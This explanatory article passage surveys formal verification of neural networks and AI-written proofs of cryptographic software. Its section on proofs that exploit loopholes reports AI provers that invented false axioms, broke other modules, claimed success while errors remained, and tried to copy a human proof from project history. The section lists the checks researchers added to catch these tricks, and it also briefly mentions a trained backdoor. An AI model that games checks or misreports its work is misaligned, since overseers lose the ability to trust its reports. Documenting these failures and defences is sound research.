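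Running a model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, is still possible and counts as a proof, but the proof is long and the approach would be impractical for longer lists. The researchers therefore worked out the models' method. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the four numbers has little effect.

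With this knowledge, a proof can group inputs together and bound the worst case in each group. One strategy is to check only lists with at most three different numbers, which reduces the number of cases from roughly 64⁴ to 64³. Shorter proofs approximate the model's large matrices with simple patterns and bound the remainder. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, five of which are shown in the table.

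| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Shorter proof using more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with simple patterns for two of the matrices | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with only a general-purpose bound on what is left over | 4 million | 0.0003% |

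The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loosens the bound by less than five percentage points. Further cuts in computation loosen the bound much more. Shorter proofs needed a better understanding of the model, and the bounds were tighter when that understanding matched the model more closely.

The method did not scale because nobody could explain part of the weights. In the matrix that controls attention, the main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, and the remainder looks like noise. This remainder does little harm in practice, but a proof has to cover the case where all the small errors combine in the worst possible way. The bound gets looser with every component the errors pass through, until it is useless. Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors. They do not prove that every method must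 face it.

Their models also leave out the ReLU layers that most transformers have. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies such layers in networks that add numbers as on a clock. Earlier researchers had either left the layer unexplained or described it by running it on every input, which doesn't shorten the description and isn't feasible for larger inputs. The paper interprets the layer as numerical integration, which adds many small contributions to approximate the area under a curve. A short formula for that area can replace a long list of cases, but finding it took a detailed study of one mathematical task, and nobody has a comparable explanation for most of what a language model does.

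### Heuristic arguments

In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center proposed heuristic arguments as a weaker substitute for proof. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by assuming that its parts are independent unless someone has pointed out a connection between them.

For example, suppose a network's right answer leads the nearest wrong one by 10 points, and 10,000 unexplained terms can each change that lead by 0.01 in either direction. A proof has to allow for a total change of 100, so it fails. But if the terms are independent and equally likely to go either way, their total has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. The lead is ten times that, so the estimated chance of a wrong answer is tiny.

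The estimate can be badly wrong if the terms are connected. An attacker could train a backdoor that pushes them all in the same direction when one pixel is bright. Someone who discovers the connection can add it to the argument and correct the estimate, but until then nothing shows that it is missing. A new fact cannot overturn a valid proof from true assumptions, so a heuristic estimate is more like careful scientific evidence than a proof. It could still be better than testing for very rare failures, since an estimate based on the weights does not require a failure to appear in a sample. Christiano and colleagues left open whether a general method for making such estimates exists.

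### Löb's theorem and successors

Another limit concerns AI systems that design their own replacements. Suppose an AI accepts only what it can prove in some logic T, and takes an action only after proving the action safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same logic. To approve the successor in advance, it would like to prove, for every action a,

if T proves that a is safe, then a is safe.

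Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, states that if T proves □P → P, where □P means "T proves P", then T already proves P. An AI that could prove the line above for every action could therefore prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

The proof starts by assuming that T proves □P → P. Gödel's methods give a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → P.

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves □L → P. It also proves □L, because a proof is something T can check. So it proves P.
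2. T can carry out the first step itself, which gives □L → □P. Together with the assumption, this gives □L → P.
3. That is equivalent to L, so T proves L. It therefore proves □L as well, and so it proves P.

If P is a contradiction, the theorem becomes Gödel's result that a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the consequences for self-modifying AI in 2013. One way around the difficulty is to give the successor a weaker logic, which the parent can prove trustworthy, but the logic then gets weaker with each generation. If the first AI starts with ten levels of logic, its tenth successor has none left.

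Despite this obstacle, the AI can prove that a particular action is safe, so it can check a successor's proposals one at a time. The theorem limits only what the AI can prove about its own logic, and the logic may still be correct. People who already accept that T proves only true statements can add this as an assumption and prove by induction that every generation following the rule takes only safe actions. They have to trust T without a proof from T itself, as anyone who relies on Lean already does.

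### Two recent impossibility claims

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) argues that an AI system cannot be safe, trusted and an AGI all at once. The paper defines a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe, and it is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

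Panigrahy and Sharan's main example is an AI, A, that judges whether programs always stop. They write a program that runs A on the program's own code. If A's output is that the program always stops, the program runs forever. Otherwise, it stops at once. A safe A cannot give the first answer, because it would be false. So the program stops, and anyone who assumes that A is safe can prove that it does. A human can therefore solve a problem that A cannot, so A is not an AGI. They extend the argument to systems that use chance, and to problems in planning and in finding paths through networks.

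The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends mostly on two definitions. Under the definition of trust, the human can assume that A is safe, but A cannot. Without that assumption, the human has proved only "if A is safe, this program stops", which A could also safely confirm. Löb's theorem explains why A cannot simply adopt the same assumption about itself. Under the definition of AGI, a single failure is decisive, even on a program built from A's own code to defeat it. People fail similar tests too. For example, nobody can truthfully answer "no" to the question "Will you answer this question with 'no'?"

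For an engineer, the result means that a reliable verifier must return "don't know" for at least one peculiar program, which is no reason to expect it to fail on a braking system. Panigrahy and Sharan say that their result does not rule out meeting looser definitions, and that these could still be useful in many applications.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the broader claim that verifiably safe AGI is structurally impossible. The paper defines a verifier as an algorithm that decides whether any given program is safe, and an AGI as a system that can run any program and modify itself without restriction. Rice's theorem then implies almost immediately that no such verifier exists. For finite machines, the paper uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can list all the statements that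 hold in every finite structure. But an operator usually wants to verify only one machine, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single fixed system can be verified at a given moment.

No algorithm can decide for every self-modifying system whether it will still be safe after its next modification, and Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can keep its certificate. This conclusion depends on allowing arbitrary modifications. If an AI installs a new version of itself only when a fixed checker accepts a proof that the new version is safe and will follow the same rule, it stays safe by induction, even if its behaviour keeps changing for ever. PerMIT is a simpler example, because its owner can replace the language model every month and the theorem about sensitive tools still holds.

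Gumbau Mezquita discusses shields and programs that carry proofs, but counts them as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. He also argues that only another AGI could supervise an AGI, and that this supervisor would need its own supervisor. The argument does not apply to proof checking, because a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof written by a far more capable system. A system that accepts only modifications it can prove safe must refuse some good ones. How much capability it would lose depends on how hard such proofs are to find, and neither impossibility theorem gives an estimate.

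## How far machine-written proofs move the limits

The difficulty of finding a safety proof depends partly on who or what is searching for it. In 2026, AI agents took weeks or hours to write the kind of proofs about ordinary software that had taken specialists years. If the same speedup applied to learned systems, several of the obstacles described so far would shrink.

### The old price

The seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler are the usual yardsticks for proof effort. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) puts each at "many person-years". *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, in Tom's Hardware, gives twenty years for seL4 and six for CompCert. These figures make sense only as person-years, the combined working time of everyone involved, because the seL4 team finished its main proof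 in 2009 after about five years. Twenty person-years for 8,700 lines of C is about two lines per person per working day, and each line of C needed about 19 lines of proof.

### A compiled Signal program

Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that agents at Google DeepMind had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal. Their system, AlphaProof Code, uses Gemini models to write Lean proofs. The team applied it to a small command-line program compiled for ARM processors and linked to libsignal, the library that implements Signal's protocol.

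Verifying compiled code in Lean starts with defining what each processor instruction does. For example, an instruction that adds two 64-bit numbers a and b returns (a + b) mod 2⁶⁴. Once every instruction is defined this way, the compiled file is a mathematical object that proofs can be about, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. According to Tom's Hardware, the agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the protocol and 5.3 million to prove that the program's instructions implement it.

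That makes about 6.5 million lines. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports the same total from the team's paper. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), which summarises the paper, reports over six million, but the short description attached to DeepMind's announcement gives "over three million". The reason for the lower figure is unclear. It matches neither part of the proof, so it may come from an earlier count.

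The proofs cover one-to-one conversations, from the first exchange of keys onwards. Against attackers with ordinary computers, the team proved four properties:

- Confidentiality: the attacker cannot read the messages.
- Authenticity: the attacker cannot forge them.
- Forward secrecy: an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: protection returns after an attacker loses access to a device.

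A separate proof shows that the initial exchange stays secret from a future attacker with a quantum computer. The proof is symbolic: it assumes that encryption cannot be broken without the key and that the attacker can combine messages only according to fixed rules. It does not cover authenticity, and Libnanews' *Signal* (2026) notes that authentication in the protocol's published specification still depends on an assumption about ordinary computers.

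The proof assumes that the basic cryptographic operations are secure. If someone found a fast way to break one of these operations, the messages would be readable even though the theorems would still be true. According to Libnanews, the low-level components appear in the proof only as contracts, which state what the components are supposed to do. The team also left out key generation and much of libsignal. Tom's Hardware points out that the proof also wouldn't cover a version of the app with extra code that copies messages to a third party.

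People still have to trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the security specifications and the definitions of the processor's instructions. This is 0.4% of the length of the proof but three times the length of seL4's C code. Human experts reviewed every specification, and the agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to recheck. The team also reintroduced two previously fixed bugs into test versions of the program. In both cases the agents proved that the faulty version violated a symbolic security theorem, so at least that part of the specification rules out some real mistakes. Two bugs are a small sample, and this check does not test the four properties above in the same way.

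Google DeepMind's verification of part of the Signal protocol took four weeks. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* reports that it found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it covered. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that DeepMind did not disclose the cost, and that earlier verification by Signal made the work faster. The same work would therefore take more than four weeks from scratch. The researchers write, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and that specifications took up most of their effort.

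### A library for $467

More is public about the cost of CryptoProver, which Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, tested on curve25519-dalek, a library that Signal uses for arithmetic on elliptic curves. People supplied a contract for each public function and a trusted library of definitions and arithmetic facts. The contract for an addition function, for example, might be

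value(add(a, b)) = (value(a) + value(b)) mod p,

where "value" converts a number from its stored form and p is a fixed prime. The agent had to write everything between the trusted library and the contracts, including specifications for internal steps. A careless internal specification cannot weaken the final theorem, because Verus, the verifier that checks the result, must still derive the original contracts from it. At one point Verus confirmed a counterexample to one of the agent's own intermediate specifications, and the agent corrected it.

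The run with Claude Fable 5 took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99 in model fees. Verus completed 2,031 checks without an error. The proof relies on 48 axioms (statements accepted without proof), all in the trusted library from the start. It has about half as many lines as the human proof and a largely different structure. A second run, with Claude Opus 4.8, also succeeded but took 62.3 hours and cost $856.55.

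The library's developers had needed three people and five months for their own proof. Sun and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly, because the 11.4 hours exclude the time people spent on the contracts, the trusted library and the order in which to prove things. They chose the library partly because a human proof already existed for comparison. Their theorem establishes that the functions return the right values, but not that the cryptography is secure or that an attacker cannot learn secrets by timing the program.

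Microsoft has applied agents to SymCrypt, the library that provides most of the cryptography in Windows. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) reports that verifying one layer of one algorithm took about six months at the start of the project. By September 2026, an agent needed about a week to specify, write and verify another whole algorithm, followed by a few days of human review. Ho, Fournet and colleagues do not claim a precise speedup, because their tools improved over the same period.

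| Project | Code verified | Formal text | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | 165,000 lines of proof | About 20 person-years |
| SymCrypt | 16,700 lines of Rust | 237,000 lines of Lean | About a week per further algorithm, plus review |
| AlphaProof Code | One compiled program | 6.5 million lines of Lean | Four weeks, cost undisclosed |
| CryptoProver | Curve25519-dalek | 196 proof functions | 11.4 hours and $466.99, after preparation |

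The division of labour also changed during the year. In the project that Klaus and colleagues described in May, AI provers handled routine lemmas, but people had to find the loop invariants. Ho and colleagues leave the invariants to agents. Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, gives a similar comparison for a component that checks memory use in the programming language Move. The work took 27 working days with AI, against an estimated five to six months without it. These estimates come from people who build the tools, but all of them show that AI saves time, and a several-fold saving seems well supported for code of this kind.

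Making proofs easier to produce also weakens the old complaint that every change to a program means proving it again. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs about a core part of Signal's newer code that run automatically and flag any change that breaks them. Ho and colleagues use agents to repair proofs when the code changes. Sun and colleagues still regard maintaining machine-written proofs as an open question.

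### Proofs that exploit loopholes

Sun and colleagues gave an early version of CryptoProver the same library with 1,178 proofs removed. After 52 hours and $1,452, the agent reported that it had completed 97.1% of the work. An audit found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented. Ten of the 11 axioms were false. Another 5 proofs had caused proofs elsewhere in the library to fail.

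The worst of them stated that any string of bytes is the compressed form of any point on the curve. A simplified version in Lean, with whole numbers in place of bytes and points, shows how much damage this does:

```lean
axiom shortcut (compress : Nat → Nat) (point bytes : Nat) :
    bytes = compress point

theorem zero_eq_one : (0 : Nat) = 1 :=
  (shortcut id 0 0).trans (shortcut id 0 1).symm
```

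Under the axiom, 0 and 1 are both the compressed form of the same point, so they are equal. Lean accepts the theorem, and any other statement can then be proved from it. The kernel is working correctly, since the theorem does follow from the axiom. Lean's command `#print axioms zero_eq_one` would list "shortcut" as an assumption, but someone has to run the command and notice "shortcut" in the output.

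The agent's instructions told it not to add axioms or break other modules, but only a third rule, against changing the specification, was checked automatically. Only that rule held throughout. When Sun and colleagues started the same model afresh, it proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45, so inability does not explain the false axioms. They now run eight checks after each round of work.

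| Way to fake success | Automatic check |
|---|---|
| Leave a proof unfinished | Count the remaining placeholders |
| Invent an axiom | Compare the names of the axioms with the original list |
| Weaken the statement | Require it to match the original exactly |
| Break another module | Verify every edited file again |
| Alter the checking tools | Compare their files with the originals |
| Copy the human proof from the project's history | Reject commands that read old source code |
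| Edit files that should stay fixed | Reject any change to them |
| Tell the verifier to skip a proof | Count the commands that do this |

The checks depend on each other. The axiom check compares only names, so an agent could rewrite an existing axiom under its old name if the files containing the axioms were not also locked. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the list covers only the loopholes they know about.

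The researchers also gave the full task to Claude Fable 5 without their checks and tools. It stopped after 7.42 hours and $1,117.17 and reported success, but five compiler errors and two verification errors remained. Its logs contain 38 attempts to search the project's history, which might have contained a proof. All of them failed because the researchers had cut off its network access.

Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that mathematicians used similar defences for a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. They confirmed that the formal statement matched the original hypothesis and that the proof used no extra assumptions. This was feasible because the hypothesis is short. Signal's 26,000 trusted lines give a reviewer far more places to miss an error.

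### Trained weights have no author

The theorems about Signal, curve25519-dalek and SymCrypt all concern code in which programmers included each step for a reason. There is therefore usually a fairly short argument that the code works, which the prover has to recover and fill in. Training produces weights without any such argument. Faster search helps when a short proof exists and is hard to find, but it does little when the only known proof is to check the cases one by one.

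If every ReLU in a network doubles the number of cases, a prover that works a million times faster can handle only about 20 more ReLUs, because a million is about 2²⁰. The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has about 17 million lines, or roughly 2²⁴. If each line settled one case, a proof of that length would cover 24 ReLUs, while an ACAS Xu network has 300. In real networks, bounds let verifiers skip most cases, but each ReLU whose bounds are too loose still doubles the number of cases.

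An AI could get round this by finding a better idea. The small network from earlier sections,

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1,

is the same function as

y = x₂ + min(x₁, x₂).

If x₁ is at least x₂, both formulas give 2x₂, and otherwise both give x₁ + x₂. The second formula writes y as a sum of two nonnegative numbers, so y is nonnegative, and the proof needs no bounds or splits. Simplifications like this one are scarce for larger networks. The short proofs about transformers that find the largest of four numbers also required people to work out the models' method first. Agents that could explain networks might therefore help verification more than agents that are good at proofs.

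Machine provers can already be useful for the written code around a network, such as the code that connects a shield to an agent's tools or the unproved bound-tightening step in the Imandra certificate checker. Agents have also helped write a verifier, Vibecheck, but it has not itself been proved correct.

GPU code will probably be harder to verify. The tool that translates SymCrypt's Rust code into Lean does not support concurrent programs, and GPU programs run thousands of threads at once. Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind told Wired, as quoted by The Indian Express, that there is "a long distance to go" before the method covers all software.

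### Replacing the network with a program

If AI can write both programs and proofs, engineers could avoid the difficulty by using a learned component only as a step towards a verified program, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose. For some tasks this is easy. The car in the cross-wind needs a controller c that satisfies

|c(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25,

where x₀ and x₁ are the last two sensor readings. The program c(x₀, x₁) = x₁ − 2x₀ makes the left-hand side exactly 0 for every pair of readings. It is one line long, the proof is one step of algebra, and the safety theorem for the car then applies without any network verifier.

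Collision avoidance is another plausible case. Engineers trained the ACAS Xu networks to imitate a policy that other software had already calculated, because the policy's lookup table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for the computers on aircraft. A program could instead choose among the actions that a proved control envelope allows. It would also have to avoid needless alerts, since pilots who get too many may start to ignore them, and a safety proof does not show that the program meets this requirement.

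For all these tasks, someone can define a correct answer without referring to the network. Their inputs are a few physical quantities, so the program does not have to infer their meaning. Sorting, scheduling, arithmetic and many kinds of control are similar. An AI may well find better programs for them than people have, and a proof then removes the need to trust the AI.

This approach has worked poorly for perception for decades. Before about 2012, researchers designed by hand the features, such as edges and corners, that a program should look for in a photograph. In that year's ImageNet contest, with five guesses per image, the best entry of that kind missed the right label 26.2% of the time, and a neural network missed it 15.3% of the time. Neural networks have dominated the field since. An AI might write a better vision program than people could, so this history does not prove that the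 task is impossible.

Even then, proving the program correct would require a specification, and nobody has one for a pedestrian detector, however well the program performs.

Reading traffic signs would be a good test of whether the list of replaceable tasks can grow. Regulations define each sign's shape, colours and symbols, so engineers could specify how signs look over a stated range of distances, angles and lighting. After they published this specification, an AI would write a program and prove that it reads every sign in that range correctly. Outsiders would compare the program with the best networks on road photographs taken afterwards. The winning tool in the 2026 competition could not prove any of the properties of the networks in the traffic-sign benchmark, so there is plenty of room for improvement.

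If the program were about as accurate as the networks on the new photographs, replacement would have worked on a real perception task. If it were accurate only on the computer-drawn signs, the proof would have succeeded only for a simplified version of real road conditions. If it became accurate only by including large tables of learned numbers, engineers would again have to verify a network. Success with traffic signs would still be little evidence that replacement works for pedestrians, because no regulation defines what they look like.
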